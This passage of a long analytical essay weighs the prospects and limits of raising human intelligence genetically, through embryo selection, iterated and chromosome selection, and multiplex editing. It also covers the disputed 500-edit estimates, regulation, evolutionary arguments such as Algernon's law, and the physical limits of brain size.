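Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people studied. Because populations have different histories, a marker that is usually inherited with the causal variant in one may be inherited with it less often in another. The study behind the estimates in *How to Make Superbabies* included only people of European ancestry, so parents with other ancestry should expect a smaller gain. This is a limit of the data and has nothing to do with any group's average ability.

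### Why editing needs the cause

Embryo selection can rely on markers, but an editor changes single letters and so has to find the causal variant among its neighbours.

Suppose that people almost always inherit five neighbouring variants together, and that only one of the five affects IQ, raising it by half a point. A study will find that all five are associated with higher IQ. An editor who changes one of them at random has a one-in-five chance of picking the causal one, so the expected gain is 0.1 points. Changing all five would gain the full half point, but four of the edits would be useless, and each of the five would carry a small risk of damage.

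Geneticists try to separate such neighbours by fine-mapping. When the body makes eggs and sperm, paired chromosomes exchange segments, which occasionally breaks up a cluster. Studying people who carry only part of the cluster helps show which part matters. With enough of these people, a statistician can estimate that one variant has, for example, a 60 per cent chance of being the cause and another has a 10 per cent chance. Someone choosing which variants to edit can then rank them by this probability multiplied by the size of the effect. A larger study would identify the causal variants with more certainty, so the same number of edits would achieve more.

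### Several rounds of selection

The largest gains from selection would come from repeating it. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine them into embryos and score the results. It would then turn cells from the best embryo back into stem cells and begin again, without anyone being born between rounds.

Suppose two couples each choose the best of ten of their embryos, and cells from the two chosen embryos are then mated to produce ten more. With a score that explains 10 per cent of the variation, the first stage adds about 5 IQ points and selecting the best of the new ten adds about 5 more, for a total of about 10 from 30 embryos. A single couple would need about 500 embryos to gain as much in one round.

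Each extra round of selection doubles the number of donors needed, unless the laboratory accepts inbreeding. Two rounds require four unrelated people, and ten rounds require 1,024. The final embryo would not closely resemble any of them, which Branwen expects parents to dislike. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each round would yield less than 65 IQ points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten, because selection reduces the genetic variation available to later rounds.

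Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* relies partly on a shorter cycle, iterated meiotic selection. Meiosis is the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes to make an egg or a sperm. If a laboratory could make cells go through meiosis and keep the products alive in a dish, it could score them, join the best ones and repeat, without making embryos. Benson-Tilsen reckons that, if someone develops the technique, it could raise a genome by more than ten SDs on the polygenic score in a few months, for about $100,000.

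Ten SDs on the score predict only about 3.3 SDs of intelligence, or 50 IQ points. The score explains over 12 per cent of the variation in IQ. Benson-Tilsen rounds this down to one-ninth, which makes the correlation one-third, so each SD on the score predicts a third of an SD of intelligence. At that rate, the seven SDs of intelligence that he wants would require about 21 SDs on the score.

The calculation is correct as far as it goes, but it has two weak points. If effects among siblings are 0.824 times as large as in the population, the 50 points fall to 41. More seriously, researchers measured the correlation in people whose scores are nearly all within three SDs of the average. Only about one person in 10^23 would reach ten SDs by chance, so nobody has observed whether the correlation holds at such a score.

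Researchers have made more progress producing eggs from stem cells in mice and rats than in humans. *How to Make Superbabies* counts about half a dozen startups working on human eggs, one of which, Conception, had raised $38 million by early 2025. Couples who cannot produce enough eggs are an obvious market, whether or not anyone uses the technique for repeated selection. Branwen put iterated selection more than ten years away, at a cost of between $1 million and $100 million. He also warned that stem-cell research has no steady trend to forecast from, and that human cloning, which people once expected soon, had never happened as far as anyone knew.

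A laboratory that could make eggs but not repeat the cycle could still offer hundreds of embryos at once. Branwen expects this to gain one to two SDs in practice. In the table, choosing among 500 embryos gains only about 10 points when the score explains 10 per cent, so even the lower end of his range seems to need a much better score than today's.

### Choosing chromosomes one at a time

A clinic choosing among whole embryos has to take each one's bad chromosomes along with its good ones, and their effects mostly cancel out. It could do far better by choosing each chromosome separately.

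A child receives 23 chromosomes from each parent. Suppose all 46 contribute equally to the variation among a couple's embryos, and a laboratory could pick the better of two candidates for each. The total gain would be √46, or about 6.8, times the gain from picking the better of two whole embryos. With a score that explains 10 per cent of the variance in IQ, that is about 13 points instead of 2. Picking the best of ten candidates for each chromosome would give about 35 points. Branwen's estimate of roughly two SDs, or 30 points, is similar.

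No one can yet make an embryo from chosen chromosomes. Reading the DNA of a sperm or an egg normally destroys the cell, so a laboratory would need a way to learn what a chromosome carries while keeping it usable. *How to Make Superbabies* proposes using tiny mechanical tools to move chromosomes from different sperm into one egg, but says there has been "virtually no research on it". GeneSmith guesses that a year's work costing $1 million to $3 million would at least reduce the uncertainty, and might bring significant progress.

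### Epigenetic state

Chromosome selection appeals to its supporters mainly because it may avoid what Benson-Tilsen calls the main bottleneck, which is getting the cell's epigenetic state right. This state is the pattern of chemical marks on the DNA that help control gene activity. A genome can produce a baby only if the right genes are active at the right time. For a small set of genes, a healthy embryo uses only the mother's copy or only the father's, and the marks distinguish between them. Biologists call this imprinting.

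Eggs and sperm acquire their epigenetic marks as the body makes them. Cells that divide in a dish for months while undergoing selection or editing can lose these marks or gain wrong ones. According to Benson-Tilsen, biologists don't fully know which epigenetic state in a sperm, egg or fertilised egg leads to healthy development, or how to put a laboratory cell into that state. He considers the genetic part comparatively easy. Chromosomes taken straight from natural sperm or eggs should already have the right marks, so a laboratory that only rearranged those chromosomes might not need to solve either problem.

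A larger study can improve a polygenic score even if nobody understands the brain any better, but it cannot repair the marks on a cultured cell. To repair them, embryologists may need to understand early development, though not thought.

### Making many edits

Editing can produce combinations of variants that none of a couple's embryos have. GeneSmith calculates that 500 edits would raise an embryo's expected IQ by about 50 points, whereas choosing the best of 500 embryos would gain about 12. He adds that the parents' IQ hardly matters, since even a very able person carries thousands of variants that lower IQ. Using only variants found in one of the parents would, by his account, reduce the gain surprisingly little.

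The number of edits possible today is much smaller. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui created the first children from edited embryos by putting CRISPR, a system that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence, into fertilised eggs. Three children were born, and GeneSmith describes them as healthy six years later. This method leaves about a day for editing before the cell divides. Later edits reach only some of the cells, making the child a mosaic, and a biopsy of a few cells could then no longer show whether the rest were sound. Using too many editing molecules at once also kills the cell. GeneSmith puts the practical limit at perhaps five edits. Even if each were worth a full IQ point, which is generous, five edits would raise IQ no more than a good round of embryo selection.

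His preferred solution is to edit stem cells in a dish. A technician could make a few edits, grow copies of the cells, read their DNA, discard the damaged ones and repeat. When he wrote in February 2025, the record was about ten cumulative edits, and his company was about to seek $8 million to show that dozens or hundreds were possible.

Edited stem cells then have to become a baby, but human stem cells lose the ability to form a whole organism soon after they leave the embryo. *How to Make Superbabies* points to work that the biologist Sergiy Velychko and his colleagues published in December 2023 as a possible solution. Biologists usually make stem cells by switching on four proteins in an ordinary cell, such as a skin cell. Velychko's team found that changing a single amino acid in one of the four, Sox2, made it bind its partner Oct4 about a thousand times more strongly. Further changes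 produced a version called super-SOX, which made stem cells about 50 times as efficiently as the standard recipe. The cells also looked like those of a very early embryo.

In the decisive test, Velychko's team grew whole mice from the stem cells, and about nine times as many survived to adulthood as with ordinary Sox2. Embryos from one cell line led to live births 90 per cent of the time. But the cells lost some imprinting, the same problem that worries Benson-Tilsen.

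The evidence in human cells covers only much earlier steps. Super-SOX switches on several markers of early embryonic cells, and the human cells it produced could join the inner part of a mouse embryo. To make a person, a laboratory would also need a donor embryo to supply the placenta and some way to keep the donor's cells out of the child. GeneSmith says researchers should first produce healthy monkeys. Velychko needed $4 million for the first step, and GeneSmith had raised about $100,000 for him in the year after the paper came out.

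If super-SOX fails in primates, researchers might instead grow eggs from edited stem cells, and the edits would be in the half of the child's DNA that comes from the egg. They might also edit the cells that give rise to sperm, then return them to the testicles to mature. Teams have grown such cells from men in the laboratory, and in monkeys transplanted cells have produced working sperm, but the monkeys first had chemotherapy to clear out their own sperm-forming cells.

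Another option is to edit a cell and then transfer its nucleus into an egg. Nuclear transfer produced Dolly the sheep, but many animals made this way have birth defects. The same technique could copy an exceptionally able adult without using a polygenic score. Branwen estimates a gain of three to four SDs from this, after allowing for the donor's non-genetic good luck, but a clone cannot be expected to surpass the donor.

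### The dispute over 500 edits

GeneSmith's figure of 50 points comes from a model that a collaborator, who posts as kman, built from a genetic study of UK Biobank, a large British research database. The model assumes that about 20,000 variants affect IQ and that their effects add. It estimates the probability that each candidate variant is a cause and its likely effect if so, then adds up the effects of the most promising ones.

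Readers quickly found two mistakes. The Biobank test is short and noisy, and people who take it twice get scores with a correlation of only 0.61, compared with about 0.9 for a good IQ test. Noise hides part of each variant's effect, so the modellers multiplied the effects by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The right factor is the square root of that, about 1.2, because noise in both the test and the retest lowers the correlation between them. The modellers also hadn't adjusted for the difference between effects in the population and effects among siblings. One reader calculated that the two mistakes together had inflated the gain by about 50 per cent. Correcting them would reduce 50 points to about 34.

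The modellers accepted the point about the square root but rejected a more damaging objection from the same reader, who thought the calculation should start from the roughly 5 per cent of variance that existing scores explain through direct effects, not from a heritability of about 20 per cent. Heritability measures how much genetic influence there is to find, while a score's accuracy measures how much researchers have found so far. The modellers replied that they use heritability only to judge how large effects are likely to be in general, and that the study's data then determine the effect the model assigns to each variant. That method is legitimate, but an outsider can't tell how well they carried it out without seeing the code.

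A longer statistical critique appeared on the same forum eleven days after the original post. Its author was less concerned with the arithmetic than with the assumption that editing variants that predict a trait would change the trait. He guessed that about two-thirds of the effects in such a study are not causal. He also thought the estimates are too large, especially the small ones. If someone picks the 500 variants with the largest estimated effects from many thousands, many will be on the list partly because chance inflated their estimates. Statisticians correct for this by shrinking the estimates towards zero.

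He later conceded that he had partly misunderstood how the software does this. It shrinks estimates within each cluster of neighbouring variants, which he now considered nearly adequate, but it does not compare one cluster with another. That omission would hardly affect the estimate for a handful of edits but could badly inflate the total for hundreds. The model already discounts doubtful variants, so one can't simply divide GeneSmith's 50 points by three to allow for the critic's guess about causes. GeneSmith and the critic disagree about whether the model discounts those variants enough.

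In a reply that appears in *All of GeneSmith's Comments + Replies*, GeneSmith promised to release the code and a full account of the method. He also gave a new estimate of about 85 points for 500 edits. It reflected three updates to the model, including an allowance of about 18 per cent for effects that work through parents.

The critic answered that this made the extrapolation problem worse. About 95 per cent of people have IQs between 70 and 130, and a model can fit them almost perfectly while being badly wrong about everyone else. An average embryo with 85 extra points would have a predicted IQ of 185. If IQ follows a bell curve, about 60 people in a world of 8 billion would score that high.

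GeneSmith gave the example of Shawn Bradley, a former professional basketball player whose height is about seven SDs above average. Many very tall people owe their height to a pituitary disorder, but Bradley does not have one, and researchers found that he carries an unusually large number of variants for tallness. Additive effects can therefore apparently take someone far beyond the normal range. GeneSmith agreed that one man is not enough evidence, and proposed checking whether polygenic scores remain accurate in people at the extremes and in livestock. He also thought that nobody could validate an IQ test above 150 to 170 at most, so the tests could not confirm it if edited children reached 185.

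One of the modellers wrote that with good enough data, a few hundred to a thousand edits could raise predicted IQ by more than six SDs, even on much more pessimistic assumptions. But he thought this probably wouldn't be safe, and he was unsure the effects would add up that far. He was more worried about combinations of variants so rare that existing studies could not detect the harm they do. *How to Make Superbabies* itself recommends keeping the first enhanced generation roughly within the range of natural human variation.

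Corrections and updates have put the gain from the same 500 edits at 34, 50 and 85 points, so none of these numbers deserves much trust. The conclusion that hundreds of well-chosen edits would add tens of points is more reliable, because it would hold even if two-thirds of the predicted gain were illusory, provided that someone could make the edits safely. GeneSmith, a software developer by training, runs a company that would profit from such edits, but he published his estimates where hostile readers could check them, and those readers found mistakes.

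### Law and clinical practice

Embryo selection is already on sale in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate IVF as such. According to Branwen, the first baby selected as an embryo using several polygenic scores was born in mid-2020.

A clause that Congress has attached to the annual spending bill forbids the FDA to consider applications for heritable editing. GeneSmith points out that no court has decided whether the FDA has authority over heritable editing. By his count in early 2025, more than a dozen countries had no law against it, and Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates allowed it in some circumstances, mostly related to health. He expects it to be used first to prevent a serious inherited disease with a single edit.

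In January 2025, Peter Visscher, one of the geneticists behind the analysis of Australian twins, and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that editing fairly few variants at once could in theory greatly reduce the risk of diseases such as diabetes and schizophrenia. They called heritable polygenic editing speculative but expected it to become feasible within three decades. In an accompanying commentary, Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell called editing embryos against disease unsafe and unproven. Their objections apply more strongly to intelligence, which depends on far more variants, each with a smaller effect.

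Investors have become interested anyway. In NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025), Greely, a Stanford bioethicist, says that when Silicon Valley brings its habit of moving fast and breaking things to reproduction, "the things you are breaking are babies". Other bioethicists told NPR they see the movement as a new version of eugenics.

Greely also told Fortune, for *Silicon Valley sets its sights on building the perfect baby* (2025), that scientists "know almost nothing about" the traits that local parents most want to influence, including intelligence and mathematical ability. This is too strong as a claim about prediction, since a score can explain 12 per cent of the variation. It is much closer to the truth as a claim about causes, which a clinic would need to know to edit for intelligence.

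## What would stop the gains?

If a laboratory could make thousands of edits without harming the cell, adding up their predicted effects would give people far more intelligent than anyone on record, but biology might not allow them. The oldest reason for doubt is that natural selection has worked on the human brain for millions of years, so any improvement with little downside should already be in everyone's genome.

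### Algernon's law

*Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) puts the doubt this way: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Algernon is a mouse in a Daniel Keyes story that becomes brilliant after an operation, but only temporarily. The reasoning is that a mutation that made people much smarter without any drawback would have given its carriers more surviving children and spread to everyone long ago. If a mutation that made people much smarter could easily arise and people still lack it, it probably has a drawback.

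Under Algernon's law, the drawback of enhanced intelligence is having fewer descendants, so the law doesn't limit how intelligent people can become. Michael Bowling made this point in a 1997 mailing-list exchange, *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, after another member cited the law as an argument against the idea of drugs that improve thinking without side effects. Yudkowsky compared it to Murphy's law, which engineers need to know so that they can design around it. He thought people could combine changes that are harmful individually but work well together, which would take natural selection eons.

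Taken literally, the law hardly applies to gene editing, because five hundred edits at once are not a simple change and none of them is major. But the same reasoning applies to each variant separately. If one version adds 0.15 IQ points and has no downside, it is odd that so many people lack it. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives a more general form of the law: if evolution could have made some change to human brains but didn't, the change is neutral or harmful for reproductive success.

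In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe ask anyone who proposes an enhancement: if it would be so beneficial, why haven't people already evolved it? They think the question often has no good answer, and that a proposal without one probably has a hidden drawback. The chapter updates an earlier one by Bostrom and Sandberg, *The Wisdom of Nature*.

Some genetic changes that would have been harmful in the past could be useful now because conditions have changed. For most of human history food was scarce, and someone whose brain burned more calories could have starved in a bad season. Today that person would only need to eat slightly more. The demands on the brain have changed too, since there has been little specific selection for reading or formal mathematics. Someone who could do algebra more easily but had a worse sense of smell would have been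 a poor hunter-gatherer, but could work well as an accountant today.

Natural selection also favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is not what most people want from their lives. Bostrom and colleagues give contraception as an example. Similarly, selection would remove a variant that made people so absorbed in hard problems that they had fewer children, however good they were at solving those problems.

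Selection can also get stuck. Without surgery and antibiotics, the human appendix is a liability because it easily becomes infected. But a smaller appendix becomes infected more often, so selection may be unable to shrink it gradually. A surgeon can remove the whole appendix at once, and a geneticist could similarly make several changes together that would each be harmful alone.

Time is another possible answer. If a variant with frequency *p* raises its carriers' fitness by a small fraction *s*, the natural logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1−*p*), rises by about *s* each generation. That logarithm has to rise by 9.2 for the variant to go from a frequency of 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent. With a fitness advantage of 0.1 per cent, this takes 9,200 generations, the figure Bostrom and colleagues give. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years, roughly as long as our species has existed.

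Finally, harmful mutations arise in every generation, and selection removes the mild ones slowly, so everybody carries some. This exception is the most promising for genetic enhancement, because removing a plainly harmful mutation need not make anything else worse.

Not every proposal passes the test. Bostrom and colleagues advise caution about stimulants such as modafinil, which let people sleep less, because sleep does more than save energy when food is scarce, and biologists understand its other functions poorly. Most genetic variants that affect intelligence call for the same caution, since nobody knows what else they do.

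### The race car

The biologist PZ Myers illustrated this worry in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), an attack on Hsu's Nautilus essay. He imagined a novice car designer who cares only about speed. The engineers tell him that nearly every part of a car affects how fast it goes, so he chooses every part, including the seats and the steering, only for speed. The car is very fast, but nobody would want to drive it. Myers thought Hsu was proposing to do the same to people, by choosing 10,000 parts of the genome only for intelligence when those parts also affect the rest of the body.

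Myers treated Hsu's 10,000 as a count of genes, which would be half of all human genes. Hsu was counting places where DNA varies, and several of these can affect one gene. But the objection does not depend on the exact number, because it would be surprising if thousands of variants affected only the brain. Geneticists use the term pleiotropy when a variant affects more than one trait.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016), where he first made the objection more rigorous. A variant that raised intelligence without any drawback should have spread through the whole species, and the variants Hsu needs have not. One of them adds 0.3 IQ points, yet only about a fifth of people have two copies, and the share is similar in populations that separated thousands of years ago. Alexander inferred that neither version can have had an overwhelming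 advantage.

He then looked for evidence that variants for intelligence generally harm the rest of the body, and found none. If they did, intelligent people should be less healthy than others, but they are healthier. According to the research Alexander cites, someone with an IQ of 115 is 20 per cent more likely to live to 76 than someone with an IQ of 100, and one study attributed 95 per cent of the link between intelligence and lifespan to genes. People with high scores also tend to be taller, commit fewer crimes, and have less heart disease and diabetes. A study of 1.2 million Swedes found that those with higher scores were physically fitter. The evidence on looks is mixed, but it doesn't suggest that intelligent people are less attractive.

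Alexander, who stressed that he is not a geneticist, considered several explanations. Harmful mutations might damage both the brain and the heart, so that people with fewer of them have better brains and hearts. In that case a laboratory could give a child the most common variant at every place in the genome, without knowing which variants affect intelligence. Or the favourable variants may have had disadvantages that no longer matter much, such as weaker resistance to infection or a need for more food.

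He also considered variants that help a person who has one copy and harm a person who has two, as the sickle-cell variant does where malaria is common. He doubted that this explains much, because brilliant people would then carry many such variants and should often have children with genetic diseases, but they don't seem to. Alexander expected that some of Myers's trade-offs are real too, and that the other effects hide them.

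This is a convincing answer to Myers for people in the ordinary range, with I.Q.s of about 100 to 150. Myers predicted a drawback that should be visible in large health studies, but the correlations are in the opposite direction.

### Why healthy clever people prove little about the extremes

Alexander was more cautious about higher scores. He reasoned that a child designed to have an IQ of 150 should have about as many harmful trade-offs as someone who has that IQ naturally, and most parents would happily accept those. At an IQ of 200 or 300, though, the harms might grow faster than the gains. He imagined ten genes that protect the heart, each with a version that favours intelligence instead. Switching one would leave nine protecting the heart, but switching all ten could be fatal. He knew of no reason to think biology works this way, but he didn't rule it out.

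Height, one of the good things on his list, shows how the gains could stop. Tall people have often had healthy childhoods. But according to a Medical Xpress (2011) report on work by Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig about the evolutionary limits of intelligence, most hearts couldn't pump blood to the head of someone eight feet tall. That is roughly nine SDs above the average man. A doctor who studied only men between five and a half and six and a half feet tall would have had no warning of this problem.

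A made-up model illustrates how easily this could happen with intelligence. Suppose that each SD of intelligence improves health by 0.1 SDs, but that distance from the average also reduces health by 0.01 SDs times the square of that distance in SDs.

| Intelligence, in SDs above average | Benefit to health | Cost to health | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | +0.16 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
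| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | −90 |

A survey of people with ordinary scores would find that intelligence and health go together, even if health were best at +5 SDs of intelligence and no better than average at +10, and nobody could survive at +100. The survey would need tens of thousands of participants to detect that the relationship is curved at all.

On Hsu's assumptions, someone two standard deviations above average in intelligence has about 200 extra favourable copies out of a possible 10,000. Almost everything researchers know about the health of intelligent people comes from people with two or three per cent of the possible extra copies.

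### What the frequencies of variants suggest

In the 2025 debate about GeneSmith's proposal, a sceptical reader objected to the comparison with chickens. The reader argued that breeders found plenty of easy gains because natural selection had never pushed chickens to be as heavy as possible. Breeding cheetahs for speed or giraffes for height would be a fairer test, the reader said, because selection has already pushed those traits hard, and human intelligence may be more like those traits.

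One of the modellers behind GeneSmith's estimates replied that if selection had already taken the easy gains, people shouldn't vary as much as they do. A standard answer is mutation-selection balance, in which new mutations keep lowering intelligence, selection keeps removing them, and people differ because of the ones it hasn't yet removed. But selection should keep these harmful variants rare, so if this process caused most of the variation, the rarer version at most places in the genome should be the one that lowers IQ.

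The modeller checked this against a large genetic study of schooling and then against a study of IQ. After correcting the estimates for noise, he compared the size and direction of each variant's effect with its frequency. The rarer versions raised the trait about as often as they lowered it, even for variants with frequencies below one per cent. He also noted that common variants account for a good part of the variation in IQ, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on rare, harmful variants.

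These results conflict with Hsu's inference that unfavourable variants are usually the rare ones. They also raise the theoretical ceiling from his cautious 30 SDs back to 100 or more, though the additive model is harder to trust when many of the favourable variants are rare.

Genetic studies of this kind measure common variants best and miss mutations that occur in only a few families, so the harmful mutations Alexander describes may still exist outside the variants that the scores use. Another reader complained that years of schooling depend on money, access and family circumstances as well as ability, but the similar result for IQ makes this less of a problem.

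The sceptical reader proposed instead that selection favoured an intermediate level of ability. In a small band of hunter-gatherers, calming a quarrel or winning friends may have mattered more than the abstract reasoning that IQ tests measure. Selection would then have worked against variants that pushed people too far in either direction, which would also produce a symmetrical pattern. In what he called a worst plausible case, the best genome might be only about three SDs from today's average.

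The modeller agreed that selection had probably either favoured an intermediate level of intelligence or favoured higher intelligence only weakly or inconsistently. A rough calculation supports him. In each generation, a trait's average rises, in SDs, by about its heritability multiplied by the proportional increase in surviving children per extra SD. If each extra SD of intelligence had brought one per cent more surviving children, and heritability was 0.5, the average would have risen by 0.005 SDs per generation, or one SD every 5,000 years. That rise would have come from thousands of variants each becoming very slightly more common.

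Myers argued that the biological basis of intelligence has hardly improved in 100,000 years, and that an infant from that time would do fine in a modern American home. At one SD every 5,000 years, intelligence would have improved by 20 SDs, so even a steady one per cent advantage would have been far too large to fit this claim. Lack of time may explain why some useful new mutations are still rare, but it poorly explains the thousands of common variants that Hsu and GeneSmith want to use. Greater intelligence must have brought little net advantage for most of that period.

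Extra ability may have failed to spread because it was of little use to people who had no mathematics and nobody to share a difficult idea with. In that case, nothing in the past prevents further gains. But if it failed to spread because it was harmful, the harm could return in people whose genes are edited.

The participants in the debate couldn't identify the harm. The modeller had checked the common suggestions and reported that IQ seemed unrelated to the brain's average energy consumption or to head size at birth. Someone suggested autism, because engineers seem more likely than other parents to have autistic children. One study found the risk about 30 per cent higher when the father's IQ was above 126, after allowing for his age. But most of that association seemed to come from the test's section on technical comprehension.

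Others argued that human intelligence can't be near its maximum, because civilisation appeared soon after people became clever enough to build it, and it would be quite a coincidence if evolution had reached the maximum just then. A critic pointed out that at least ten separate groups invented farming within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that people had been clever enough for a long time but needed a better climate. A supporter answered that the ice age began only about 115,000 years ago, so if people had reached their full ability well before then, they could have begun farming in the previous warm period. This is a decent argument that the present average isn't a natural maximum, but it doesn't show how much higher the maximum is.

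### The physics of a larger brain

Adding neurons, the obvious way to improve a brain, makes the brain larger. Its axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, then have to be longer, so signals take longer to arrive. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and speeds up the signal by only about 40 per cent.

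If a brain doubled in volume and kept its shape, the distance across it would grow by 26 per cent. A signal would have to travel 26 per cent faster to cross it in the same time, so by the same rule the axon would have to be about 59 per cent wider. This longer, wider axon would take up more than three times as much space. Since the brain would only have doubled, long-distance wiring would fill a larger share of it, even before anyone added axons to connect the new neurons.

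Larger brains are a compromise between compactness, speed and connectivity. In species with larger brains, wiring takes up a greater share of the volume, axons are thicker but not by enough to prevent delays, and each neuron connects directly to a smaller share of the others. Larger brains also divide into more specialised areas, which reduces the need for long connections. But long connections seem to matter for intelligence. In a 2009 study led by Martijn van den Heuvel, people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate stops tended to have higher IQs.

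Smaller neurons would shorten the distances. Primates have already gained a lot this way, because their neurons stay small as their brains grow. According to Scientific American, the human brain has about 100 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent brain with as many neurons would weigh 45 kilograms. But much smaller neurons would be too noisy to use.

The noise comes from ion channels, valves in the neuron's membrane that open to let charged atoms through and so produce the electrical signal. They are so small that heat alone can jolt them open. One accidental opening makes no difference in a thick axon, which has many channels, but it can set off a false signal in a very thin one.

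Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated how thin an axon can get. Laughlin told Scientific American that axons "became impossibly noisy" at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer ion channels would open by accident less often and so cause fewer false signals, but they would take more energy to operate.

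The brain makes up 2 per cent of an adult's weight but already uses about 20 per cent of the energy the body consumes at rest. In a newborn, it uses 60 to 65 per cent.

Food scarcity no longer limits the brain's energy supply for most people in rich countries. If an adult uses 1,700 calories a day at rest, the brain accounts for about 340 of them, and the extra food needed to double that would cost less than a dollar or two. A fetus is harder to supply because its energy has to come through the mother, and a larger brain also has to get rid of more heat.

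Head size at birth used to be a severe limit. Walking upright constrains the shape of the pelvis, and human babies are already as large as the birth canal allows. According to an article in Inference, they are helpless because they are born while their heads are still small enough to get out, and much of the brain's growth comes later. Being born even earlier wouldn't help, since premature birth is a leading cause of infant death. Caesarean delivery largely removes the limit. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest prolonging the brain's growth after birth, which would have been very risky for a hunter-gatherer's child but is much less risky now.

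Neither surgery nor food can make a signal travel faster or an ion channel less noisy, because those limits come from neurons themselves. But Laughlin doubts that they set a fixed maximum on brain function, the way the speed of light limits how fast anything can travel. He expects diminishing returns instead.

### A limit near +5 SDs or near +100

Physical limits can't rule out five SDs, because at least a few people have already reached that level. If von Neumann was six SDs above average, he got there with ordinary neurons in an ordinary skull. This doesn't prove that editing could reliably produce such people. At a heritability of 0.5, we would expect genes to account for only about three of those six SDs, and upbringing and luck for the rest. An embryo edited to a predicted +5 SDs would therefore probably have a more extreme genome than von Neumann had.

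The arguments that could justify a limit near +5 SDs are evolutionary. Trade-offs might get worse with each added variant, or there might be a steep drop beyond an ancestral optimum. Neither argument has much direct evidence. One supporter of editing in the 2025 debate conceded that it was plausible, though unlikely, that gains would stop not far beyond +5 SDs. He found it much harder to believe that they would stop at two or three. That seems fair, since people at +3 SDs are not obviously harmed by trade-offs.

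At +100 SDs, the physical limits become serious. Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4. If that correlation were entirely causal, each extra SD of brain size would add 0.4 SDs of intelligence, and gaining five SDs through size alone would take 12.5 SDs of brain size. One SD is roughly a tenth of the average brain, so the enlarged brain would weigh a little over three kilograms. Gaining 100 SDs the same way would take a brain of about 36 kilograms, which would use five times as much energy as a whole resting body does now. Even Hsu's lower ceiling of 30 SDs would take a brain of about 12 kilograms.

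Nobody proposes to raise intelligence through brain size alone. Another advocate of the genetic route guessed that the variants fall into several groups. Some interfere with how the brain works, and removing them would make it run more smoothly. Others scale the brain up, by making it larger or improving its blood supply. Still others shift resources between kinds of thinking, for example towards mathematics. He had no idea how much each group could add, and he considered aiming for +9 SDs potentially quite dangerous.

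The gains from all of these would eventually run out. There is only so much sand to remove, wiring and heat limit scaling, and resources given to mathematics have to come from somewhere else. It is hard to say whether the gains would run out at +8 SDs or +20. But to reach +100, thousands of variants would have to keep improving how a brain thinks long after the easy repairs were finished, without relying on a brain that is much larger or uses much more energy.

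## What does the comparison of breeding birds with building airplanes show?

Based on biology, the limit of human intelligence could be anywhere from about 5 to 100 standard deviations above the mean. Critics of the genetic route often try to get around this uncertainty with an analogy. They argue that falcons remain falcons however long someone breeds them, and that no falcon will ever overtake a jet.

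### Slaves, birds and eagles

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of control in machines and animals, made an early version of the argument, about slaves, in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956). A later collection of his papers reprints it in the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. Ashby thought people had built a civilisation they no longer understood, and that their first instinct would be to look for another Napoleon or Archimedes to manage it. He expected little from the search. A chart of adult IQs by the psychologist David Wechsler had almost nobody above 150 and nobody above 200, and Ashby concluded that "man's intellectual powers are as bounded as are those of his muscles".

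Ashby compared this to the Romans, who often faced engineering problems that required great strength. Very strong slaves were useful for such work, and Ashby supposed that the Romans sometimes thought of breeding stronger ones. He called such plans misdirected, because the real gain came when James Watt's steam engine let people use power from nature. By Ashby's figures, a modern workman has a thousand horsepower available, though his own muscles supply only about a tenth of one. An "intelligence-amplifier" with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

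The mechanism Ashby had in mind is clear, even though an IQ of a million means nothing, since an IQ is a rank. A stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running, because he only has to lift the coal, and burning it supplies the power. A medieval engineer could have objected that no machine gives out more work than a man puts into it. Ashby wanted a machine that would amplify thinking in the way the factory's engine amplifies the stoker's work. He regarded thinking as mainly a matter of selecting among possibilities, and he believed that people of average ability could build such a machine.

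His evidence for a limit is weak. On a bell curve, only about one person in 76 billion has an IQ above 200, so Wechsler's chart would have been empty above that score whether or not a human brain could reach it. A chart of broiler chickens' weights in 1957 would also have been empty at four kilograms, although breeding later produced chickens that heavy.

In a draft chapter from about 2006, Yudkowsky predicted that building a Boeing 747 would be easier than enlarging a living bird or fitting one with jet engines. The printed chapter, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), leaves out this comparison and the draft's section on human enhancement.

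He was arguing against a deliberately extreme proposal, in which engineers scan a human brain, run it as software and upgrade it. To improve the scanned brain, he argued, they would need to understand in detail how its parts contribute to intelligence, and by then they would know more than enough to build an AI. He didn't rule out the upgrade, but he thought it would be easier to build the AI (the 747) first and have it upgrade the brain (the bird). He said he was not strongly confident of this.

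Much of this argument doesn't apply to the genetic route, because a clinic can select embryos by polygenic score without knowing what any part of the brain does. A reader made the same point in reply to another of Yudkowsky's essays, writing that simple statistical studies could find the combinations of existing genes that usually go with high intelligence.

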